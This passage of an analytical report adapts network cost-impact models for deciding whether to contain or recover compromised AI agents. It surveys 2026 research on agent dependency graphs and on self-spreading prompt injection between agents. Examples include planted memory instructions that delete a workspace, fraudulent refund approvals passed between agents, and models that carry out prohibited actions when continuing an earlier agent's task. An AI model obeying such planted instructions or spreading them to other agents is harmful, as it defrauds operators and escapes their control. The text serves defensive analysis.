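All three rules used the same test for recovery, so the comparison is about where to patch. In each period the attacker had a 30% chance of taking a step, and 30% of the defender's actions came too late to stop the attacker's next step.

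Over 1,000 attacks on the sample network, the cost-impact method cost 42% less than the containment-first rule. It did no better than patching the latest exploit, as the researchers expected. Every service in this network depends completely on the component where the attacker enters, so any good strategy patches that component.

The larger test used random networks with 10, 20 or 50 components. The researchers generated 100 networks of each size and ran 100 attacks on each. They linked flaws to components at random, and each attacker targeted one of the flaws that would do the most harm to the final services. The table gives average costs in the model's units, in which one patch has a direct cost of 2.

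| Components | Cost-impact, immediate detection | Containment-first, immediate detection | Latest exploit, immediate detection | Cost-impact, two steps missed | Latest exploit, two steps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.49 | 7.40 | 3.52 | 5.04 | 6.13 |
| 20 | 2.71 | 5.96 | 2.74 | 4.16 | 5.12 |
| 50 | 1.84 | 4.01 | 1.80 | 3.33 | 4.13 |

With immediate detection, the cost-impact method cost 53–54% less than the containment-first rule. With delayed detection, the saving was 46–51%.

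Most of that saving is possible without the benefit formula. When detection was immediate, the patch-the-latest-exploit rule achieved almost the same result without estimating costs. On the 50-component networks, its average cost was 2% lower than that of the cost-impact method, although the cost-impact method had the lower cost on 64 of the 100 networks. Neither rule routinely takes healthy components offline to get ahead of the attacker.

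The formula becomes useful when the defender notices the attack late. When the defender had missed two steps, the cost-impact method cost 18–20% less than patching the latest exploit, and it was cheaper on 86 to 94 of the 100 networks, depending on their size. By then the attacker holds several components and has more ways forward, so closing only the latest flaw isn't enough. The cost-impact method saves money by sometimes patching flaws the attacker hasn't exploited yet. The simulations therefore support containing the attack in some cases and letting it continue in others.

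The researchers also varied the detection delay on the 20-component networks:

| Attack steps missed before the defender responds | Saving over patching the latest exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 17% |

The percentage falls slightly after two steps because the total cost keeps rising under both rules. Better decisions offset only part of the cost that late detection adds.

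Further tests kept the delay at two steps and varied the costs. The saving shrank when the services were worth more, because closing a healthy component to protect it cost more and the best strategy moved closer to patching the latest exploit. In most cases, the saving grew when recovery cost more relative to patching, because preventing another compromise then saved more. The smallest saving in these tests was 12%.

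### What the saving rests on

The model counts only lost availability as loss. If an attacker copies the whole central database without slowing it down, η is 0 and the service loss is 0. The simulated attackers were trying to disrupt services, so none stole anything. In the retailer's case, the agent keeps answering customers while it pays a fraudster, and none of the formulas include the bad refunds.

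The recovery test has a different fault when the compromised component still works, because it assumes the component provides nothing until someone repairs it. For the retailer's agent, the test would count restored service as a benefit of recovery, even though the service had never stopped, and would leave out the refunds that recovery prevented. An operator using it would reach the right decision only by luck. This analysis does not yet include losses to outsiders.

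"Containment" also has a narrow meaning in the simulations. The containment-first rule patches healthy components ahead of the attacker, and each patch takes two periods. Soikkeli and colleagues left the option of cutting links between components to future work because their graphs did not include the necessary network connections. The 53–54% saving is therefore relative to one slow and disruptive form of containment, and is little evidence of how isolation would compare. Revoking the refund-system access of the retailer's agent, for example, could take seconds and leave the rest of the agent working.

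In the model, the defender estimates the benefit of recovery by assuming that a recovered component stays clean until the end of the horizon. In the simulations, though, the replacement has the same flaws as the original, so an attacker can exploit it again. The estimate is too high whenever the flaw is still open. In the earlier example, recovery was worth up to $36,000 because it restored normal service for 18 hours. If the attacker took the new copy down again after three hours, recovery would be worth $6,000.

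The attacker's speed also matters. A simulated attacker can take at most one step per period, and the defender can replace a component in the same time. If the attacker has a 30% chance of taking a step each period, the chance of two steps in two periods is 9%. At 90% per period, that chance would be 81%, so leaving the next component exposed would be much riskier. The simulations did not include attackers who take several steps during one repair.

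The researchers' own group describes a similar scope. Imperial College London's *resilient systems*, a page about the group's work, describes choosing between containment and recovery as hard where availability is fundamental. It reports that favouring recovery is sometimes more cost-effective and that the time to detection is a significant factor. Soikkeli's 2022 thesis, *Improving resilience to cyber-attacks by analysing system output impacts and costs*, describes the wider method as intended for attacks that can disrupt a system's function.

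### Spare capacity and the price of an outage

Later work from the group examined how a company can prepare for an attack so that an outage costs less. In *Redundancy Planning for Cost Efficient Resilience to Cyber Attacks*, Soikkeli, Casale and colleagues modelled an online business with 260 simultaneous customers to study how many spare servers it should keep.

The researchers' assumptions rule out letting an attack continue. Once the company detects an attack, the attacker can gain no further access but immediately causes as much disruption as their existing access allows. Recovery is complete only when the company has removed the attacker, who could otherwise repeat the same actions. The researchers used recovery times of 3 hours, based on a report about attacks that flood a service with traffic, and 72 hours, based on a survey of breaches with an economic impact. They left out attacks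 that only steal data.

The cost of an outage also depends differently on its length. In the 2019 model, each period of downtime adds to the loss. Here the company's contract allows a certain amount of poor service each month. The company owes no refunds if it stays within that allowance and a full refund to customers, $13,000 in total, if it goes over. An outage ten times longer than the allowance therefore costs no more in refunds than one that barely exceeds it.

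A contract like this could reverse the retailer's decision. One version in the study allowed about 7 hours and 12 minutes of poor service a month, which would cover the six-hour shutdown if there had been no other outage that month. Another allowed 43 minutes, so the company would owe the full refund within the first hour and nothing more for the other five. In both cases, $2,000 an hour would be the wrong figure for the service loss.

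Spare servers helped when an outage could exceed the allowance. Identical spares made little difference, because an attacker who could break into one server could usually break into its copies. Spares with different software, and so without the same flaws, worked better:

| Server plan | Expected cost in a month with an attack |
|---|---|
| Reference plan, with no added servers | $6,931 |
| Best plan using identical servers | $6,447 |
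| Best plan including different servers | $3,795 |

The different servers cut the expected cost by 41% compared with the best identical servers. When recovery took 3 or 5 hours and the contract allowed more than 7, the company owed no refund and the extra servers only added expense.

Detection had a larger effect than spare capacity. With the best identical servers, raising the chance of detecting each attack step from 10% to 50% cut the expected cost from $10,854 to $3,954, not counting the cost of better detection. At a 10% chance of detection, adding different servers saved only about $2,900. The researchers caution that better detection can be hard to achieve because of the cost of handling false alarms.

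Spare servers also cost money in months without an attack. Soikkeli, Casale and colleagues therefore calculate a "time until loss":

time until loss = saving in a month with an attack / extra running cost per month

The best plan that includes different servers saves $3,136 compared with the reference plan in a month with an attack, but costs about $574 more to run each month. It pays for itself if attacks come at least once every five and a half months or so. An industry report cited in the paper found that large companies outside the top security performers had a moderate breach every two months and a significant one every nine. At those rates, the plan would pay for itself against the moderate breaches, but not against the significant ones alone.

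The calculation changed considerably when the researchers added business lost after an attack. In one test, which assumed that longer disruptions drive away more customers, the time until loss rose by only 3% when recovery took 3 hours, but by up to 124% when it took 72 hours.

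## What an agent's tool-dependency graph supplies and what it lacks

The cost-impact model can calculate the impact of isolating a component only if the defender already has a dependency graph and a value for each final service. For an AI agent, the equivalent graph is a tool-dependency graph, whose nodes are the agent's model, tools, memory, data sources and any other agents it works with.

Suppose a larger retailer than the one in the earlier examples runs an agent that provides two services. Answering order questions is worth $6,000 an hour and needs the model and the order database. Issuing refunds is worth $4,000 an hour and needs the model and the payment tool. If a service stops whenever something it needs is offline, these made-up figures give the following losses:

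| Isolated component | Services that stop | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Order questions and refunds | $10,000 |
| Order database | Order questions | $6,000 |
| Payment tool | Refunds | $4,000 |

Once the model is offline, isolating the database or the payment tool as well costs nothing more.

This calculation is easy because the example states what each service needs. In 2026, several research teams built graphs of agents and their parts, mostly to find security flaws, explain failures or track risk. The graphs were not built to estimate the cost of an outage, and they contain only some of the information needed to do so.

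### Graphs built from source code

Developers often write agents with frameworks, which are software libraries with standard constructions for attaching a tool to an agent or letting one agent hand work to another. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentFlow, a program that uses these constructions to build a graph without running the agent. The program recognises 143 constructions from five frameworks, but it does not cover finished products such as Claude Code.

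AgentFlow's graph has six kinds of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (mainly tools), memory, and control policies such as a rule that a person must approve an action. Three sets of edges connect them:

- Component edges link an agent to the model, prompt, tools and memory that its developer gave it.
- Control-flow edges run from an agent to the tools it may call and the agents it may hand work to. If an approval rule applies, the edge passes through it.
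- Data-flow edges show where information can travel, including from an agent to a tool and back, and into and out of memory.

In the AgentFlow paper's example, one agent searches the web and can hand work to a second agent, which can send email after approval. Neither agent's code directly calls the other's, so ordinary code analysis could miss the connection. AgentFlow finds it in the line that declares the handoff.

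Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects to test AgentFlow. On a sample of 60, it analysed 59 and timed out on one. The median graph had 17 nodes and 28 edges. Of two earlier tools, one produced medians of 4 nodes and no edges, and the other 2.5 nodes and 2 edges.

An analysis can find more edges and still get some of them wrong. The closest evidence on accuracy comes from a hand check of 100 AgentFlow warnings that a prompt could influence a powerful tool. Two of the researchers checked the warnings and confirmed 73. In another 25, the path existed but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed, so the path was real in 98 of the 100 cases. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for links between tools, with 96% of a hand-checked sample correct.

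Missing edges are a bigger problem for a cost model. If the graph lacks the link between refunds and the payment tool, isolating that tool appears to do no harm. Wang and colleagues also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but had triggered no warning, and found 9 missed risks. The causes included tools attached at runtime and developers' own wrappers.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) builds many small graphs instead of one large one. Each graph centres on a single sensitive operation, such as deleting a file, running a command or calling an external tool. The other nodes represent the surrounding code, inputs that may influence the operation, points where less trusted information enters, possible safeguards, and the type of external effect. Most of the edges have names such as "may guard" because the analysis finds possible relationships without proving them.

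Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, produced 23,866 graphs from 67 code repositories in about 51 minutes on a laptop. Every operation got a graph, but most of the graphs had no evidence of where the operation's input came from:

| Type of operation | Share with evidence of where the input came from |
|---|---|
| Writing files | 84% |
| Reading files | 65% |
| All operations | 41% |
| Calling external tools | 11% |
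| Controlling a browser | 2% |

The retailer's agent acts mainly through external tools, for which there is little evidence. AgentSecGraph also found no evidence of the privileges with which any operation runs. The graph would look the same whether a payment tool's credentials limited it to small refunds or let it pay out any amount.

### Graphs built from past runs

A trace records what an agent did during one run. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) turns traces into graphs whose nodes are agents, decisions, tool calls and outside resources such as files and database rows. Execution edges record the order of events, which the trace already contains. Dependency edges record which earlier steps a later step relied on, and these are harder to find. For example, a booking agent might read a price, hold a reservation and then confirm it. The confirmation is valid only if the price is still current, but the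 trace shows only the order of the three steps.

Zhao therefore labels each dependency edge by the evidence for it:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Observed | The trace shows the access, such as an edit to a named file |
| Declared | Extra logging recorded what the step read or wrote |
| Inferred | The analyst assumed the link |

The simplest assumption is that each step relied on every earlier step. A run of 29 steps would then have 29 × 28 / 2, or 406, dependency edges, but these would contain no information beyond the length of the run.

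Zhao used observed edges to build graphs from 3,114 runs in six collections, covering database tasks, coding and web browsing. About 8% of all runs, and 18% of those in one collection, had no dependency edges. An observed edge shows only that two steps touched the same resource or identifier. In one collection, Zhao linked each important database change to every earlier database read because the traces did not show which reads had mattered. Nobody has labelled what the agents relied on in these runs, so the accuracy of the edges is unknown.

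One of Zhao's tests compared the graphs with altered copies in which each step relied on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. Both versions predicted which runs would fail about equally well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the altered copies scored 0.0003 higher on average. The test could have missed a real difference, because moving the edges this way cannot change two of the four graph measurements it used. Still, a cost model depends on which component a service relies on, and the test provides no evidence that the graphs' edges identify that component correctly.

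### An inventory for auditors

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that combines an agent's permanent parts with its past activity. The graph is called Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's parts. One layer contains the agent's code, model, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The other contains what happens during a run: incoming content, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. Edges connect nodes within each layer, between the layers, and between agents, and can show, for example, that an action wrote to memory. The graph also stores security details, such as how trustworthy a source is and whether the user confirmed an action.

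Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, an agent platform, in four steps:

1. They took the permanent parts from code and configuration files.
2. They converted logs of model calls, tool calls and file access into activity nodes.
3. They added monitoring inside OpenClaw to record how it assembled prompts and how the model's output affected later steps.
4. They connected the nodes and attached the security details.

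They then staged four attacks. In one, the attacker disguised an instruction to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, which the agent saved to memory and carried out in a later session. The graph connected the deletion to the original message, and it also reconstructed the other three attacks. Four staged attacks can show that the method works, but not how many edges it misses. Li and colleagues note that the graph will be incomplete if a platform doesn't log events such as memory reads. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the model, so the graph would not help if someone had.

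### Graphs of dependencies between agents

*Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a graph for financial institutions that run many agents. Each node is a whole agent, and an edge means that one agent uses another's output or calls it as a tool. The edges come from configuration files in which developers declare what each agent depends on, so any dependency they leave out will be missing from the graph.

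If an agent fails a test of its behaviour, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. They prove that this rule always blocks exactly the agents reachable from the failed one. In a simulation with 17 agents and 15 edges, the failure of a trade-execution agent blocked 6 agents and left 10 running. The simulation illustrates the rule, but it cannot test whether declared dependencies match real ones.

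The blocking rule works like strict dependency in the network model. One of the blocked agents sends alerts about trading limits and relies on two others, one sound and one blocked. If it could do half its work with the sound one, its availability would be 0.5. A reporting agent that relies equally on this alerting agent and on another sound agent would then have an availability of 0.75. Blocking both the alerting and reporting agents keeps bad data out of the reports, but it turns two partial losses of service into complete ones.

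### Matching the graphs to the network model

The table compares these graphs with the inputs that Soikkeli and colleagues need:

| Part of the network model | What the agent graphs supply | What the operator still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Models, tools, memory, prompts and agents | The services that customers use, and any fallbacks |
| Dependency edges | Tools and agents that an agent may call or has called | Which of these each service needs |
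| Dependency functions | Only the blocking rule in the graph between agents | A rule for how each service responds when a component fails |
| Service values | None | The value of each service per hour |
| Attack links | Untrusted inputs, sensitive operations and possible safeguards | How much of a component's availability each attack removes |
| No cycles | Guaranteed in trace graphs and required in the graph between agents | A way to handle loops |

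The closest thing to a service value is the impact score in the graph between agents. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj rate each agent from 1 to 10 by the worst harm a wrong or manipulated output could cause. That score helps estimate the cost of leaving a compromised agent running, while a service value measures the cost of turning it off. A chatbot that only gives shop opening hours could have a low impact score and still save the company a lot of staff time.

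Even a complete set of attack links would leave out the bad refunds, because those links measure only lost availability.

### What an agent can call and what a service needs

An agent's model chooses its tools while it works. Wu and colleagues point out that the order of tool calls can vary between runs even when the inputs are similar. In their tests, agents at first followed only 27% of the tool sequences that the researchers had extracted as possible. An automatic process that refined the prompts raised the share to 95%.

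A graph built from code therefore lists calls that an agent could make, and a trace lists calls that it made in the past. Neither directly shows which tools a service needs. Suppose the retailer knows only that its agent has access to the model, the order database and the payment tool. It might represent the agent as a single component that depends on all three, with both services depending on the agent. The choice of dependency function then has a large effect on the estimated loss:

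| Isolated component | Loss based on what each service needs | Estimate with strict dependency | Estimate with degraded dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $10,000 | $10,000 | $3,333 |
| Order database | $6,000 | $10,000 | $3,333 |
| Payment tool | $4,000 | $10,000 | $3,333 |

The three options appear to cost the same under both single-component estimates. On those figures, the retailer would have no reason to isolate the payment tool instead of the model, even though that would save $6,000 an hour.

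Traces can improve the estimate by showing how often each service uses a tool. If 30% of order questions are about the returns policy and never use the database, isolating the database costs 70% of $6,000, or $4,200 an hour. The retailer would first have to sort past runs by service, because the trace graphs do not show which service each run belongs to.

Past use may also be a poor guide to what happens when the agent loses a tool. The model might find the answer elsewhere or invent one. If it invents one, the service can appear fully available while giving customers false information.

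### When staff can do part of the work

A fallback can reduce the cost of isolation. If human staff can do 20% of each service's work while the model is offline, the retailer keeps $2,000 of the $10,000 an hour, and isolating the model costs $8,000 an hour.

None of the three standard dependency functions gives this result. If the staff count as a second supplier alongside the model, the functions give:

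| Rule | Availability with the model isolated | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 | $0 |
| Degraded | 0.5 | $5,000 |
| Strict | 0 | $10,000 |
| Actual | 0.2 | $8,000 |

Giving the staff an availability of 0.2 doesn't solve the problem. The redundant rule would treat them as no help. The degraded rule would average 0 and 0.2 to get 0.1, and it would also rate a fully healthy service at 0.6.

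A weighted average that gives the model 80% and the staff 20% produces the correct loss when the model is offline. But it also predicts that the service loses 20% of its value when the staff go home and the model is working normally.

The definition of the dependency graph that Soikkeli and colleagues use allows other functions, so the retailer could write one that fits:

availability of order questions = max(model, 0.2 × staff) × order database

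Each name stands for that component's availability, and "max" selects the larger of the two values. The result is 0.2 when the model is isolated, 1 when the staff are absent but the model is working, and 0 when the database is offline. Refunds would use the same formula with the payment tool in place of the database. Multiplying by the database's availability matters because the strict rule would turn the 0.2 back into 0.

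The $8,000 figure holds only if the staff can still use the database and the payment tool. If the retailer stops the agent by disabling an account that the staff also use, it loses the fallback too, and the cost returns to $10,000 an hour.

### Agents that depend on each other

The network model calculates a component's availability from that of its suppliers, so it has to calculate the suppliers' availability first. This is impossible when two agents depend on each other. Suppose a writing agent needs comments from a reviewing agent, which needs drafts from the writing agent. Under strict dependency, the formula is satisfied if both agents are available or if neither is, so it cannot determine whether the pair is working again after an outage.

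Some loops are easy to remove. In AgentFlow's data-flow edges, a tool call can create a loop because the agent sends information to the tool and the tool returns a result. For a cost calculation, the operator can keep only the agent's dependency on the tool. This does not remove loops between agents that depend on each other.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj handle these loops by giving each agent a separate node for every round of work, up to a fixed limit. With two agents and five rounds, the graph has ten nodes and no path leads back to an earlier one. The calculation can then proceed, but isolating one agent requires removing all five of its nodes at once.

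The trace graphs in GRADE have no loops for a similar reason, since every dependency edge runs from an earlier step to a later one. But a defender isolates components, not past steps, and merging each agent's steps into one node can reintroduce loops.

Another option is to treat the whole loop as one component. If none of the agents can work without the others, this gives the correct service loss for isolating any of them. It does not help the operator choose which one to isolate, and it overstates the loss if some agents can keep working alone.

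### Edges that carry both data and planted instructions

The network model links an attack graph to a separate dependency graph. In an agent, the two overlap because the model receives data and instructions in the same input. The OpenClaw attack, for example, used the memory connection that normally supplies the agent with useful notes. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent's components, dependencies, weaknesses and safeguards into one graph, then searches it for possible attack paths. It tests each path by running the agent, because code analysis alone cannot show whether the model will ever call a vulnerable tool.

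The overlap gives the operator a first draft of the attack graph. Starting from a suspect component, the operator can follow the data-flow edges to see where planted instructions might go. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a delivery note in the retailer's order database:

order database → model → payment tool

Isolating the payment tool costs $4,000 an hour and prevents fraudulent refunds, but the model still reads the planted text while it answers customers. Isolating the database costs $6,000 an hour and keeps the planted text from reaching the model. In a conventional network, a patch can often close a flaw without cutting the connection. Here, the agent needs the database connection to answer order questions, and the planted text arrives through that same connection.

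The two graphs do not overlap completely. A tampered model file can reach the agent through a software update, which might not appear in a graph of the agent's data. Also, some data cannot carry instructions, such as an order status that can only be "packed", "sent" or "delivered". If the database returned only these statuses, the delivery note would never reach the model.

Some edges can carry planted instructions even though the services barely need them. For example, if the retailer's agent can do 95% of its work without its saved notes, disconnecting its memory costs about $500 an hour and stops a false approval stored there from reaching the model again.

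## How a compromise spreads between agents

In the network cost model, each step of an attack exploits a known software flaw, and a patch closes it. A compromise can spread between agents without such a flaw. Suppose the retailer's support agent has the false approval in its memory and mentions it in a handover note to an agent in the accounts department. The accounts agent saves the approval, and both agents now pay bad refunds. Each has done its ordinary job of reading, storing and writing text, which engineers cannot patch out without ending the service.

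According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on multi-agent security, a planted instruction may stay with the agent that first reads it, spread to other agents, persist in shared state, or gain authority when one agent delegates work to another. Delegation can raise the losses, for example if a support agent with a $100 limit passes the instruction to an accounts agent that can pay suppliers.

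A compromise can also spread through ordinary software flaws. Matsuoka describes an AI-driven worm that found and exploited these flaws on a test network of 33 machines, copying itself to an average of 20.4 of them in seven days. An attack graph for agents therefore needs to include software exploits too. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses a network-defence simulator whose hosts are language-model agents, which the attacker takes over with planted instructions.

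The operator's graph may be missing some connections. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one of them, two supposedly separate software environments could exchange data because both had joined the same default network. Turning off the receiver's network access blocked the transfer.

### The reproduction number

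Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number R, the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes. For a group of similar agents, it is:

R = contacts per hour × chance that a contact passes on the compromise × hours before removal

If R is above 1, the outbreak tends to grow. If R is below 1, it dies out, and the expected total number of compromised agents, including the first, is 1 / (1 − R).

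The retailer's choice affects the last factor. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two agents an hour read something a compromised agent has written, and each has a 10% chance of adopting the false approval:

| Hours before removal | R | Expected total compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | No limit in this model |

The retailer's first estimate was based on a constant rate of damage. If the compromise can spread, the damage per hour rises with the number of compromised agents, and a six-hour wait for each clean copy is long enough for that number to keep growing.

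*AgentWorm* (2026) calculates R for a self-spreading attack by multiplying an assumed five contacts by the success rate measured for each model. The success rate was 40% for the most resistant model, which gives an R of 2.00, and 84% for the least resistant, which gives 4.20.

The same work models occasional clean-up, after which an agent can become infected again. If γ is the chance of cleaning an infected agent in each cycle, k the number of contacts and p the success rate, the infected share settles at:

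infected share = 1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + k × p)

Even with the most resistant model, about 95% of agents stay infected when the chance of clean-up is 5%. By this formula, the infection disappears only if the operator cleans more than two-thirds of infected agents in every cycle.

### Two classes of agent

A single value of R can mislead when agents differ. Matsuoka gives an example with two classes of agent. Networked agents can send messages and write to shared storage. More isolated agents still read some of what the networked ones produce. Each entry below is the expected number of new, lasting compromises that one compromised agent causes before someone removes it. Matsuoka chose the numbers for illustration, not from measurements.

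| Source of the compromise | New networked, no controls | New isolated, no controls | New networked, with controls | New isolated, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

If the classes had no contact with each other, an outbreak in either would die out, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But networked agents also infect isolated ones, which infect networked ones in return. To include this loop, Matsuoka calculates the spectral radius of the matrix, its largest eigenvalue. This is the factor by which each generation of infections eventually grows or shrinks. For a matrix with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, it is:

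spectral radius = [(a + d) + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

Without controls, this gives (1.20 + √0.97) / 2, or 1.092, so the outbreak grows by about 9% per generation. With controls, it gives (0.47 + √0.0849) / 2, or 0.381. The controls are message isolation, quarantine for imported material, startup settings that agents cannot change, and faster removal. Starting from one networked agent, the expected numbers of new compromises are:

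| Generation | No controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.02 |

Wu and colleagues use the same kind of matrix and give a formula for the expected size of an outbreak that dies out. For Matsuoka's matrix with controls, the formula gives about 1.7 agents, including the first.

When a and d are both below 1, the loop between the classes makes the outbreak grow if bc is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d). Without controls, bc is 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.1375, so the outbreak grows. Reducing b, the spread from networked to isolated agents, from 0.40 to just below 0.25 would stop the growth. An operator may therefore not have to isolate every agent, and a dependency graph could help find the connection that costs least to weaken.

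Getting just under the threshold gives little protection, though. With b at 0.24, the expected outbreak is still about 144 agents, while cutting that connection completely reduces it to 4.

### Measured spread

The best measurements of R come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026). It simulated 36 small groups of people, in which each person had a personal AI assistant with a private memory. All the assistants in a group ran on the same model. They could not message each other, and they read and wrote files only when their users asked. The users passed the files on. Each test began with one poisoned file.

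A second test ran three groups of 30 people, with three poisoned files in each group, for up to 60 time steps. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the small groups, and the values of R come from the large ones.

| Model | Adopted the planted goal after reading an infected file | Assistants reached | R, steps 0–15 | R, steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
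| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

Early in the attack, R was 1.66 for all models together. It later fell below 1 without intervention, because few uninfected assistants remained. By the end, the attack had reached 60–80% of the assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those on the two most susceptible models. The estimates of R are rough because each rests on three runs and 19 to 30 early infections. One assistant that infected 19 others raised the estimate for Kimi-K2.6.

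The attacker in the network simulations took one step at a time, whereas several infected assistants can spread the compromise at once. Even so, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because assistants did not come across infected files very often.

The most infectious 20% of assistants caused 69% of the transmissions, and 53% infected no others. The three that infected the most others were also the most widely read in their runs. Isolating widely read agents first could therefore prevent a large share of the spread, but it may also disrupt the many other agents that use what they write.

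Infected assistants sent their files to a service run by the attacker, which restored any part of the planted text that had been lost. Without that service, the attack reached only 21% of assistants in a test on a different model. The researchers also tuned the attack to each model, which took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna, although the model calls for Luna cost only about $199. They did not test the strongest models available.

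*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied how ideas spread between agents by persuasion. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages, then lost everything except their files before the next meeting. If an agent carrying an idea has probability p of passing it on at each meeting, the idea tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents.

The success rate was 55% when an agent had saved the idea in the file that the harness adds to every prompt, and 17% when the agent had used another file. The thresholds are therefore about two and six meetings, respectively.

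Papadopoulos and colleagues tried the same methods on a local copy they built of Moltbook, a social network for agents, but could not produce a message that kept spreading through its posts. They also found no evidence of very successful spread on the real Moltbook, although they identified several attempts.

A harmful plan can also pass between agents without an attacker. Wu and colleagues told four models to continue unfinished tasks in which an earlier agent had been about to do something prohibited. The models carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the same action directly. The test covers only one handover, so it does not show that the behaviour would keep spreading. The researchers also used a modified model to write the unfinished tasks rather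 than taking them from real failures.

### Removing the first agent

Once a compromise has spread, isolating the agent where it began is not enough. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) let attacking agents act for one round before applying a defence. When the defence covered only the attacking agents, and not the agents they had already influenced, attack success in the third round was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when it covered both groups.

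Repairing agents one at a time can fail to stop a compromise from spreading between them. In 100 runs of a four-agent pipeline, *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) found that contamination rose from 40% to 75% along the pipeline. Checking what passed from one agent to the next blocked all of it, but fixing a single agent's state did not.

Controls on communication can also get in the way of useful work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for the loss of efficiency and task performance that comes with stronger controls. Zhou and colleagues' results give some idea of its size. They compared a defence that expels suspected agents with INFA-Guard, which replaces attackers with healthy agents and corrects the replies of those they influenced. The table gives task-level success on school maths problems while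 the team was under attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Expel suspected agents | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| INFA-Guard | 93.3% | 96.7% |

With GPT-4o-mini, expelling agents gave a worse result on these problems than doing nothing. It helped in three of the four other tests with that model and made no difference in the fourth. The scores also depend on how well each defence identifies the right agents. Since the teams were under attack, the results do not show how much ordinary work a healthy team loses when one agent is missing.

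In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue that removing or blocking agents disrupts useful work. Their system corrects the source of the contamination and reruns the steps that depended on it. This raised task-level success from 75.0% to 91.7% for an attacked chain of agents solving maths problems.

### Copies with the same weakness

If two agents run on the same model with the same instructions, an input that deceives one will often deceive the other. Suppose ten agents read a planted message that has a 10% chance of deceiving each of them. The chance that it deceives all ten is one in ten billion if their responses are independent, but 10% if they all respond in the same way. The expected number of deceived agents is one in both cases, but the risk of losing all ten at once is much higher in the second.

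Real copies fall somewhere in between, because responses vary from run to run. Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster. Matsuoka adds that a faulty update or a widely shared message can reach many agents directly, so the reproduction matrix does not count these cases as spread between agents.

The redundancy rule in the dependency graph can therefore overstate the value of a backup agent. If the main agent and its backup read the same planted note, the retailer may have to isolate both.

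A replacement agent has the same weakness as the agent it replaces, just as a recovered but unpatched component does in the model by Soikkeli and colleagues. In their model, the attacker has to act again to exploit that weakness, but an infected file can compromise the replacement agent without further action from the attacker.

Suppose one in five files that a cleaned agent reads is infected, and the agent adopts the planted goal 69% of the time when it reads an infected file, the lowest rate in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. If the reads are independent, the agent has a 77% chance of being compromised again after ten files. Clearing its memory does not help if the shared files stay in use. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, found that some memory systems still return entries marked as invalid to the agent, which may then act on them.

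The closest thing to a patch is a warning in the agent's instructions, and the evidence on warnings is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, even to new attacks developed to get past it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the planted text. But Matsuoka reports that in the *AgentWorm* experiments, the most specific warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. With five contacts per agent, a 37% success rate still gives an R of 1.85. In the same experiments, running the agents in temporary isolated environments kept the attack from changing their permanent settings and stopped the whole chain.

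Using a different model for the replacement may also help. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' paired meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to attacks that often worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. If half of a company's agents ran on an immune model and contacts were random, an R of 1.66 would fall to 0.83. Spare servers with different software offer a similar benefit. But attacks developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash as well, so the retailer would need to test the replacement against the planted text before relying on it.

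## Ways to contain a compromised agent and what each costs

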